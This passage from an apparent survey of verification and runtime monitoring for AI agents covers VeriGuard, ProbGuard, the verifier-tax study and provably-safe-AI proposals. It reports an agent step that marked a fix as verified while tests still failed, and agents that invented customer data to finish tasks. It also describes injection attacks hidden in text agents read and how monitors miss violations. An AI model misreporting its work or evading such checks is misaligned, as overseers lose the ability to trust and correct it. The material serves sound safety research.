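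Three workflows per group is a small sample, and the passing ones may have been better for reasons unrelated to the check. A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers repaired the fault that Lean had found, by giving the steps of one failing software workflow access to the conversation history. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52% to 62%, and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%. Having a language model score the workflows worked less well. GPT-5.5 rated the same six software workflows from similar descriptions and gave the three failing ones higher scores on average than the passing ones.

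The preconditions and postconditions could also be wrong, since a language model wrote them. People checked all 1,460 in the tested workflows and found 36 errors, but correcting them changed none of Lean's verdicts. LLMExec fails more often. After each run, the system can compare the results with the postconditions, using code where possible and a language model's judgement elsewhere. In one workflow that had passed Lean's check, this comparison traced a failed repair to a step that had marked the fix as verified while tests were still failing.

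### A proof about the code that screens actions

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, prove something about the code that decides whether an agent may take an action. Given a request such as "don't email anyone outside the company", a language model writes a screening function $p$ in Python, along with formal conditions for its inputs and its results. After some ordinary tests, a program called Nagini tries to prove

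$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\},$$

which means that if $C_{\text{pre}}$ holds when the function starts, $C_{\text{post}}$ holds when it finishes. If the proof fails, the language model revises its work and Nagini tries again.

The theorem covers a function that takes structured inputs, such as a list of email addresses. While the agent is running, a language model must extract those inputs from the agent's text. VeriGuard's instructions include an example in which a message to "alex@example.com and Dona Jhonson" yields the address dona@example.com, which appears nowhere in the message. If Dona's real address is outside the company, the function will approve the email and its proof will still be valid. The conditions could also be wrong, so Miculicich and colleagues want users to check that the conditions match their intent.

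In tests on Agent Security Bench, attackers tried to take over agents, for example by hiding instructions in text that the agents read. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded 50% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the language model. No attacks succeeded against VeriGuard, but none succeeded either when a language model judged whether each action broke the rules, without any proof. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attacks stopped succeeding before the proof tool, Nagini, was added. The benchmark therefore can't show how much protection the proof provides, although the proof may matter in cases the benchmark doesn't include.

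VeriGuard's measured advantage over the unproved judge was in completed tasks, which the theorem doesn't cover. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of their tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the judge. Most of that depends on what happens after the screening function detects a violation, as a further test with the same model showed:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
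|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Tell the agent to make a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Stop the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Agents with the same kind of proved function can thus complete none of their tasks or 63% of them. Blocking allowed actions can also keep an agent from completing a task. In a test of rules for agents that browse the web, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of the forbidden actions, but the rules allowed about 9% of the actions it blocked. A function that satisfies its conditions can still miss forbidden actions and block allowed ones if the conditions or the extracted inputs are wrong.

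### Risk estimates learned from earlier runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds a statistical model of what an agent tends to do. It reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state, and recorded runs show how often one state follows another. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 times, so that transition gets a probability of 16.8%. *ProbGuard* also adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, so that transitions missing from the recordings don't get a probability of zero.

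The result is a Markov chain, which is like a Markov decision process without choices. For each state, PRISM computes the probability that the agent will stay safe, and a monitor intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

The theorem behind the method guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that with enough recorded runs the computed probability of staying safe is within a chosen margin of the true one. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. A weaker guarantee, covering only the property the monitor checks, needs between 185 and 1,016 runs. They recorded 30 runs per task and acknowledge that this is too few for the theorem to apply. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 25 points when estimating a single probability from 30 independent runs,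 so an estimate of 90% would be compatible with a true value of 65%.

The other main assumption is that what happens next depends only on the present state, and more runs would not remove it. A robot that left the kitchen to collect a parcel and one that has forgotten the stove count as being in the same state, though the first is much more likely to come back in time. The theorem doesn't cover errors caused by leaving such facts out of the state. Once the monitor has warned the agent, the agent is also in a situation that the recorded runs didn't contain.

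In the household tests, an agent built on GPT-4o mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs without a monitor and completed 59.4% of its tasks. When the monitor stopped the agent as soon as its estimated probability of staying safe fell below 90%, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.6%, but completion fell to 10.4%. At least 87% of runs therefore ended with neither unsafe behaviour nor a finished task. When the monitor instead warned the agent and let it continue, the agent behaved unsafely in 14.1% of runs and completed 47.7% of its tasks.

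Setting the monitor to warn earlier also produced more false alarms. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested it on simulated driving, with software that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation. At 70%, some warnings came much earlier, but the monitor raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

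Koohestani's AgentGuard is a similar system that keeps updating its model while the agent works. Users can ask about completion as well as safety, such as how likely a software agent is to fix a bug or how many more steps it will probably need. The model it learns is a Markov decision process, and the suggested query returns the highest probability of success under any choice of actions. This can exceed the agent's own probability of success. In Koohestani's illustration, an agent that has formed a hypothesis about a bug searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. If searching the code led to a fix 60% of the time and looking for similar calls did so 20% of the time, the query would return 60%, but the agent would succeed in 50% of runs.

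The model checker's result is proven for the learned model, but Koohestani gives no bound on how much that model may differ from the agent's real behaviour. Developers also have to define the states by hand. The system is a proof of concept without published test results, so its forecasts of task completion are neither guaranteed nor supported by measured reliability.

### Contracts between layers

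Some facts that matter for safety become available only during the task. Suppose a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock. Software can check in advance that the plan avoids rest periods, but it can't check until later whether a clinical procedure is under way in Room 15. A sensor can detect a resident stepping into the robot's path only while the robot is moving. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this example in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* to argue that no check made at a single stage can establish that an agent is safe.

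They propose three layers of checks, which cover the plan, the present conditions and the robot's movements. Each layer has a probabilistic contract. If its assumptions hold, it delivers a stated property with at least a stated probability, and that property is what the next layer assumes. Let $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$ be the probabilities that the three layers deliver their properties. Then

$$P(\text{safe}) \geq p_U + p_O + p_F - 2,$$

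because the probability that at least one layer fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. Three layers at 99% each give at least 97%, whether or not their failures are related. If one also knows how reliable each layer is when the earlier ones have succeeded, multiplying the three probabilities gives the exact figure:

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \cdot p_{O|U} \cdot p_{F|OU}.$$

Another formula in the paper is wrong. It starts with the first bound and adds the probability that both layers fail, for each pair of layers. The paper presents the result as a tighter lower bound. Suppose all three layers fail together in 10% of runs and never fail otherwise. The system is then safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives a lower bound of 100%. An operator should worry about this case because several layers may depend on the same language model and fail for the same reason.

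The two valid formulas are theorems, but nobody can yet supply trustworthy probabilities for them. Each step of a run depends on the earlier ones, which violates the usual assumption of independent samples, and an update to the language model can change every probability. Bensalem and colleagues therefore call their bounds "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates". They also acknowledge that the contracts cover only safety, so a layer could satisfy its contract by blocking every action. In their example, the robot follows its contracts but skips Room 15, so the caregiver still has to check on the resident.

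### What a review of 38 studies found

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies, published from 2022 to May 2026, on how to specify, verify and enforce rules for language-model agents. They found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan for a whole task. Monitors covered single steps or short stretches, and most methods that checked a plan in advance needed a predefined, finite workflow.

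The review also rated the evidence for the field's nine main claims on GRADE, a scale that medical researchers use. Two claims reached "Moderate" and seven got the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of those seven rested on one or two studies in narrow domains. For example, the drop in unsafe behaviour that ProbGuard achieved by warning its household agent comes from a single study.

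The review has gaps. One person did the original screening, and when the review team repeated the search in September 2026, it returned only 13 of the 38 studies. It also found ten that the first search should have found, including Koohestani's paper on AgentGuard. Lean4Agent is also missing from the 38. Neither system contradicts the main finding, because Lean4Agent assumes that each step can succeed and AgentGuard estimates success without bounding the error. But the review may have missed other studies, so its finding does not prove that no such system exists.

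### The verifier tax

Dantas and colleagues attach most importance to a result they call the verifier tax. In their summary, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The original study doesn't support the conclusion that the blocking kept the agents from finishing.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench. In the simplest setting, the agent acted directly. In the strictest, the same language model also planned each step and checked each proposed action against the company's rules. It could reject an action up to three times in a turn, after which the software accepted the last proposal anyway. With an intermediate setting, the study covered 2,970 runs. The table compares the simplest and strictest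 settings:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The agents almost never completed tasks safely, even without the checker. Adding the checker did not lower the rate of safe completion in any row, and it raised the rate by four points in one.

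The 94% figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, where nearly every completed task still broke a rule. The most common violation was inventing data. In one run without a checker, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task. The checker would probably have allowed the lookup too, because its instructions required it to approve any tool that searches for a customer. If a checker has to allow the most common violation, many completed tasks can still break a rule even when it blocks most of the violations it recognises.

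When the checker rejected an action, the agent sometimes recovered. One airline agent tried to change a booking before verifying the customer's identity. After the rejection, it asked for the details, received them and finished the task safely. Sah and colleagues emphasise how rarely agents recovered, but their agents also failed most tasks when the checker rejected nothing. Across the settings with a checker, agents completed 21.3% of runs with no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% of runs with only rejections, 13.1% of runs with only tool errors and 7.7% of runs with both. Tool errors were thus associated with a larger drop in completion than rejections were. These differences may partly reflect task difficulty, since harder tasks are more likely to produce rejections and errors.

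The clearest drawback was that planning and checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens per run. For GPT-OSS-20B on the airline tasks, the average rose from about 32,500 tokens to 90,100.

It is uncertain how far these results extend to other agents. The models had 9 and 20 billion weights, far fewer than the leading ones, and each had to check its own proposals. The study also used all 50 airline tasks, although an earlier review, which Rabanser and colleagues relied on, had found errors in 24 of them. In the household tests of ProbGuard, where the monitor ended the run, safety did greatly reduce the number of completed tasks. VeriGuard's agents completed far more tasks when the software reported which rule they had broken and prompted them for a new plan. A hospital would therefore have to measure how a checker affects its own agent under the hospital's chosen response to violations.

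Sah and colleagues suggest replacing part of the language model's checking with ordinary code that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared earlier in the session. A monitor can enforce this rule because it depends only on what has already happened, and engineers could prove that the monitor's code is correct. The agent could no longer look up an invented John Doe, but to finish the task it would still have to get the real details from a customer who is reluctant to give them.

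## Can checking the results make up for an unreliable agent?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will act correctly, but for some tasks a simple program can check what it produces. Suppose a hospital asks an agent for next month's nursing rota. Every shift needs four nurses, nobody may work two shifts in a row, and nobody may work during a booked holiday. Finding such a rota may be hard, but checking one takes a few lines of code and a fraction of a second. If the code never accepts a rota that breaks a rule, and the hospital uses only rotas the code accepts, every rota in use will follow the rules, however the agent produced it.

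This guarantee is about the result, so it still holds if the hospital switches to another language model. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models. If a model produces a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again. But a checker can enforce only the rules that somebody wrote down, as Tolmach and Klaus stress.

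Checking provides safety but not liveness. It keeps bad rotas out of use, but it can't make the agent produce a good one. If the agent fails, the hospital at least finds out that it has no rota and can ask a person to write one.

### How much retries help

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and one attempt does not affect the next, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

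$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An agent that gets the rota right 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and needs 3.3 attempts on average to succeed. The 97% is the agent's pass@$k$ score for $k = 10$. A sound checker can pick out the attempt that succeeded.

The formula assumes that $p$ is the same for every task. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance at every task, while another always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest. Both succeed on 50% of first attempts. After ten attempts per task, the first agent has completed 99.9% of the tasks and the second still only 50%. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a set of arithmetic problems. Models with similar first-attempt scores could likewise end up solving very different shares of the problems.

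Even leading models often fail to produce a result that a checker will accept. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks in which they had to convince a verifying program that a true statement was true. The researchers included only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete within the time limit when it had a reference solution to follow. Without the reference solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 62 tasks over three runs. In eight of the 40 tasks that required exchanging messages with the verifier, it found the right method but failed, for example because it broke the rules of the exchange.

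The total varied by only about two tasks from run to run. If every task had had a 62% chance of success, it would typically have varied by about five. Sol therefore probably failed many of the same tasks each time, although three runs are too few to be sure. That would limit the benefit of retries.

### Checks that sometimes accept wrong results

Retries are harmless only if the checker is sound. Suppose that a checker accepts every right result but also a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, and that the agent keeps trying until something passes. The share of accepted results that are right is then

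$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications in the study that Tolmach and Klaus cite. The table compares a judge with that error rate with a much stricter one:

| Agent's success rate per attempt | Accepted results that are right, if $f$ = 25% | Accepted results that are right, if $f$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 10% | 31% | 92% |
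| 1% | 4% | 50% |

A pass from the same judge is thus much less reliable on hard tasks than on easy ones. If the agent can't do the task at all, every result that passes is wrong, and a judge with $f$ = 1% has a 63% chance of passing at least one in 100 attempts. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't make the accepted results more likely to be right.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

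In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published a large application of output checking. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes.

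Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes an input to the library. Anthropic turned the expected outcome of these tests into formal statements about the compiled programs. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code).

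Fuzzing could never establish this, because there are more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs of that size. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of a block of memory. A proof attempt finds such errors because it fails at the point where the statement is false.

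The theorems describe a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with all its library code built in, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. They don't cover multithreaded programs, libraries loaded while a program is running, faulty hardware or functions that the entry points never call. A library could still misread every date in a file without crashing. Claude did not prove every target, so Anthropic published the formal statements of the unproved ones for others to attempt.

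Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and OpenNET both put the total length of Claude's proofs at 180 million lines. OpenNET also reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. But Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines.

For comparison, Kleppmann notes that the proof of the operating-system core seL4 is 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years, or about half a working day for each line of C. But that proof shows that seL4 does what its specification requires, which is much harder to prove than the absence of crashes. Claude proved something closer to this for one piece of code, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for that compression format.

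Other groups have extended the approach to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux process on x86, the processor family in most servers and many personal computers. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the unmodified code of Signal, the encrypted messaging system, as compiled for the type of processor in most phones. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof. Users have to trust Lean's kernel and about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which somebody should read carefully but which are about 1/250 the length of the proof.

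Proofs about compiled code also leave less of the underlying software unproved. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib written and proved correct in Lean. The fuzzing found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that supports Lean programs while they run. The proof covered only the zlib code. A proof about the whole compiled program would have had to cover the runtime too.

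### How errors build up over many steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake. If each step goes right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task, 100 steps succeed with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

For 1,000 steps, the figure is about 1 in 23,000. An agent does better than this if it repairs its own mistakes and worse if an earlier mistake confuses it.

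With a sound checker, the number of steps an agent must take depends heavily on how often its work is checked. If the checker looks only at the finished result and the agent starts again after each failure, the 100-step task takes 2.7 full runs on average, or 273 steps. The 1,000-step task takes about 23,000 runs, or 23 million steps. If the checker can examine every step and the agent repeats only the step that failed, the 1,000-step task takes about 1,010 steps, including repeats.

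### A million steps by voting

Voting can replace a checker when no program can tell whether a single step is right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves, so an agent that gets 99% of moves right would make about 10,000 mistakes.

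The system asks a language model for one move at a time. Each request contains the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, but no earlier history. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the request until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other, then passes that answer to the next step.

In the least favourable case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Let $p$ be the probability that a vote is right. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ votes ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ votes ahead. Since the original contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, it is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely as the new one. This is true of every such pair of sequences, so the right answer wins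 that many times as often as the wrong one, which gives

$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

This is the formula that Meyerson and colleagues use. Raising it to the power 1,048,575 gives the probability of a perfect solution. For votes that are right 99% of the time, the results are as follows:

| Required lead $k$ | Wrong decisions | Perfect solution | Average votes per step |
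|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost never | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | almost never | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

One extra vote per step therefore raises the success rate from 34% to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a lead of six would be enough to complete a billion steps 99.9% of the time.

The steps have to be small for this to work. If each request covered 1,000 moves, the system would get only one entirely correct answer in every 23,000 samples, on average. Meyerson and colleagues assume that somebody has already divided the task into suitable steps. They also gave the model a correct strategy, so the experiment tested whether it could follow instructions, not whether it could work out the strategy itself.

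The full run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model with a per-step error rate on the order of one in a thousand, and required a lead of three votes. If the error rate was exactly one in a thousand, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

### When the voters share a mistake

The calculation assumes that votes on the same step are independent and equally reliable at every step. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time on average, but on one particular step it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer the other 40%. The right answer wins that step 23% of the time with a required lead of three votes, 16% with a lead of four, and less than 2% with a lead of ten. More votes make the result worse because they make the model's most common answer more likely to win, and on this step that answer is wrong. Ten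 such steps in a million would hardly change the average accuracy, but the system would almost never complete the task.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none on which it was wrong both times. By the $3/n$ rule, that result is compatible with two wrong votes on about 300 of the million steps. If errors were independent, two wrong votes on the same step should have occurred at most once or twice in the full run. They occurred considerably more often when the software accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones.

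The system therefore discards such answers and asks again. Once an answer passes about 700 tokens, the model is wrong roughly 10% of the time. Few answers are that long, so discarding them hardly changes the average error rate, but it removes many of the shared mistakes, though not all. One step took 18 rounds of voting, so the vote must have been close, and the whole run could have failed there.

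Voting also doesn't protect against a mistake in the input that all the voters share. If the strategy in the request were wrong, the voters could agree unanimously on every step and still be following the wrong strategy. Using different language models might make shared mistakes rarer, but models trained on similar text can still make the same ones.

For the Towers of Hanoi, a short program can replay the moves and confirm that every move was legal and the discs ended up on the right peg. This check is sound, so anyone can use it to be certain that the run succeeded. The voting formula alone would support only a prediction of success, which assumes that errors are independent.

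### Keeping the parts that passed

When a long attempt fails near the end, most of the work may still be right. Suppose a task has two problems, and an agent solves each 10% of the time. If it must solve both in the same attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 9.6%. If it can keep a right answer to one problem while it works on the other, the chance of solving both with ten attempts at each is 42%.

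Liu and colleagues analyse when this is reliable. In their procedure, an agent attempts a step, a checker accepts or rejects the result, and the agent keeps the first result that passes. After $R$ rejections in a row, the whole task stops. Suppose that, as long as all earlier results are right, the checker rejects an attempt with probability at most $\rho$, and at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the results it accepts are wrong. Then all $N$ steps finish correctly with probability at least

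$$\big[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\big]^N.$$

The first factor is the chance that an attempt passes the check within $R$ tries, and the second is the chance that the accepted result is correct. In the paper's example, a task has 100 steps, the checker rejects half of all attempts, and 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the task succeeds at least 95.6% of the time. The agent may need up to 1,200 attempts but makes fewer than 200 on average.

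Retries improve only the first factor. If 1% of accepted results are wrong, the bound for 100 steps can't exceed 37%, however many attempts the agent makes. An agent with no checker that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps has the same figure. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of success over 100 steps requires that fewer than about 0.05% of accepted results be wrong, and doubling the number of steps roughly halves that limit. A system that can repair earlier mistakes may do better than the bound.

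A developer with an unreliable checker can run it several times on each result. Liu and colleagues show that requiring every check to agree can make acceptance so rare that the work required grows much faster than the length of the task. A majority vote avoids this under suitable conditions. Both calculations assume that the checks make independent errors, but repeated checks won't catch a mistake that the checker always misses.

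Their experiments don't test these theorems directly. Four DeepSeek models worked on pairs of unrelated mathematics problems, so the answer to the first contained nothing useful for the second. They solved the second problem 36.2% of the time when the request left out the first problem, 57.2% when it included an answer to the first, and 58.3% when it also included the reasoning. The improvement may have come from other differences between the requests, such as their instructions. The scores count an attempt as successful if any of several continuations was right, even if the answer to the first problem was wrong.

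Claude's translation of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean is a better illustration. The theorem is that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. The final result depends on 29,511 smaller theorems, all of which Anthropic rechecked at the end. If each had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody had checked them, the chance that all were right would have been about 1 in 7 trillion. For a 95% guarantee, the bound of Liu and colleagues would allow fewer than two wrong results per million accepted, a standard that a proof checker can meet but a language model acting as a judge can't.

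Reliable checks were not enough to complete the work. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the theorem statements and their dependencies. They used this graph to decide what to prove next. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof.

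### Which tasks have cheap, sound checks

Output checking works best when a right answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Examples include the nursing rota and splitting a large number into its prime factors, which anyone can check by multiplying them together. For problems in the class NP, every instance whose answer is "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time.

For some problems with no known certificate of this kind, a checker can still test the answer by questioning the agent. Suppose an agent claims that two networks of numbered points are different, meaning that no renumbering turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its numbering and asks the agent which one it was. An agent with enough computing power can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and its chance of passing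 23 rounds is about 1 in 8 million. Shu and colleagues used this method for some of their tasks. In principle, such questioning works for every problem in PSPACE, though the agent may need an impractical amount of computation to answer.

A software crash is easy to detect, but a shop's website that applies the same discount twice keeps running normally, so the fault is harder to catch. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how a program should work, and says they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The paper tests four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. Neither a model's report of a logic bug nor a search that finds none is proof.

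Many projects combine a sound check with a weaker one. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. Lean has checked all 18,898 theorems about the copies. But Python has no precise official definition, so no proof can show that the copies match it. Andrews and Zhang test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviews the work. The project has produced 418 bug reports, which people can confirm by running Python.

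Most freelance work has no check that accepts only correct results. If the hospital asks an agent to design a leaflet for patients, a program can check the page size and spelling, but a person has to judge whether the leaflet is clear. Retries therefore take a lot of the reviewer's time. If one draft in 20 is good enough and each takes ten minutes to review, finding a good one takes more than three hours on average. The more bad drafts there are, the more likely the reviewer is to accept one by mistake.

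In physical work, a failed attempt can also change the conditions for the next one. For the delivery robot, the formula for independent retries would give a success rate approaching 100% at each stage, but the actual rate in the robot's model is 87.5% because some attempts ruin the parcel.

An agent can avoid some of these losses by retrying before it acts. When PRISM rejects a list of rules, the system of Arya and colleagues tries again, and no robot has to move until a list passes.

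## Should high-stakes agents be required to carry a proof?

Some researchers want the law to require a machine-checked proof of safety before any powerful agent can act. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a way to do this. Developers would use AI to discover how to do a task, then have it write ordinary code for the task and a proof that the code meets a specification. Computer chips would check the proof and run only code with a valid one.

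Their main argument is that an AI system can't prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is, and that a small program can check any proof it offers using little computation. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone. The design program, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any of these points.

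Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the code with proofs will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example of the alternative, in which a program examined a neural network that had learned to add and wrote Python code for the same method. Researchers then proved the code correct for all numbers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach but illustrates its limits with a physicist, who can usually program a rocket-steering method they have discovered, but not the method they use to recognise their own mother. If chips ran only proved code, people would have to give up many things that neural networks do well.

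Tegmark and Omohundro compare their rule to drug approval, and Tegmark said in the talk that selling advanced AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. However, drug approval is a precedent only for requiring evidence before a sale, which is a weaker rule than requiring a proof. A drug company gives the regulator the results of trials on samples of patients, and those results are measured rates with error margins.

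### Levels of assurance

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability that it violates its specification, so certainty isn't required. The guarantee needs a world model, a specification and a verifier, the program or method that produces the guarantee. The specification should state how much risk society accepts. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, include more possibilities than could really occur.

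They rank the methods for each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
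| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: a tool that keeps generating inputs to make the system fail | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier searches the system's possible states and bounds how much it has not covered, while a level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Anthropic's proofs about software libraries would reach level 9, but their specification would be at about level 3 because they mainly rule out crashes.

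A high level doesn't mean the answer is right. The algebra behind the delivery robot's 67% belongs at level 10, but the figure is 11 percentage points too high.

Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone are not enough for dangerous systems. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

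### Can the physical world be modelled well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, also discusses bridges but points out that structural engineers' models only estimate how likely a bridge is to fail. Dickson expects proofs about AI systems in the physical world to cover, at best, rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods.

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had used a formal tool to rule out bugs in the lander's software, but its proofs did not cover the parachute or the weather. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

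Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data would also be hard to get. Researchers at Google used 1.4 petabytes of storage to map about a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

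A commenter on Dickson's article objected that nobody had proposed such simulations. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It could check each order against a list, without simulating anyone's body. The objection is fair, but the narrower theorem gives less protection, because it wouldn't cover a pathogen missing from the list, or one that an attacker orders in short pieces from several suppliers and joins later.

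Omohundro argued in another reply to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. That works well for a program's own behaviour, such as proving that it never writes outside its own memory. But another commenter pointed out that engineers can't prove a program will never send a series of normal-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. To state that requirement, they would need to know about every system the program might reach and all the ways those systems could fail.

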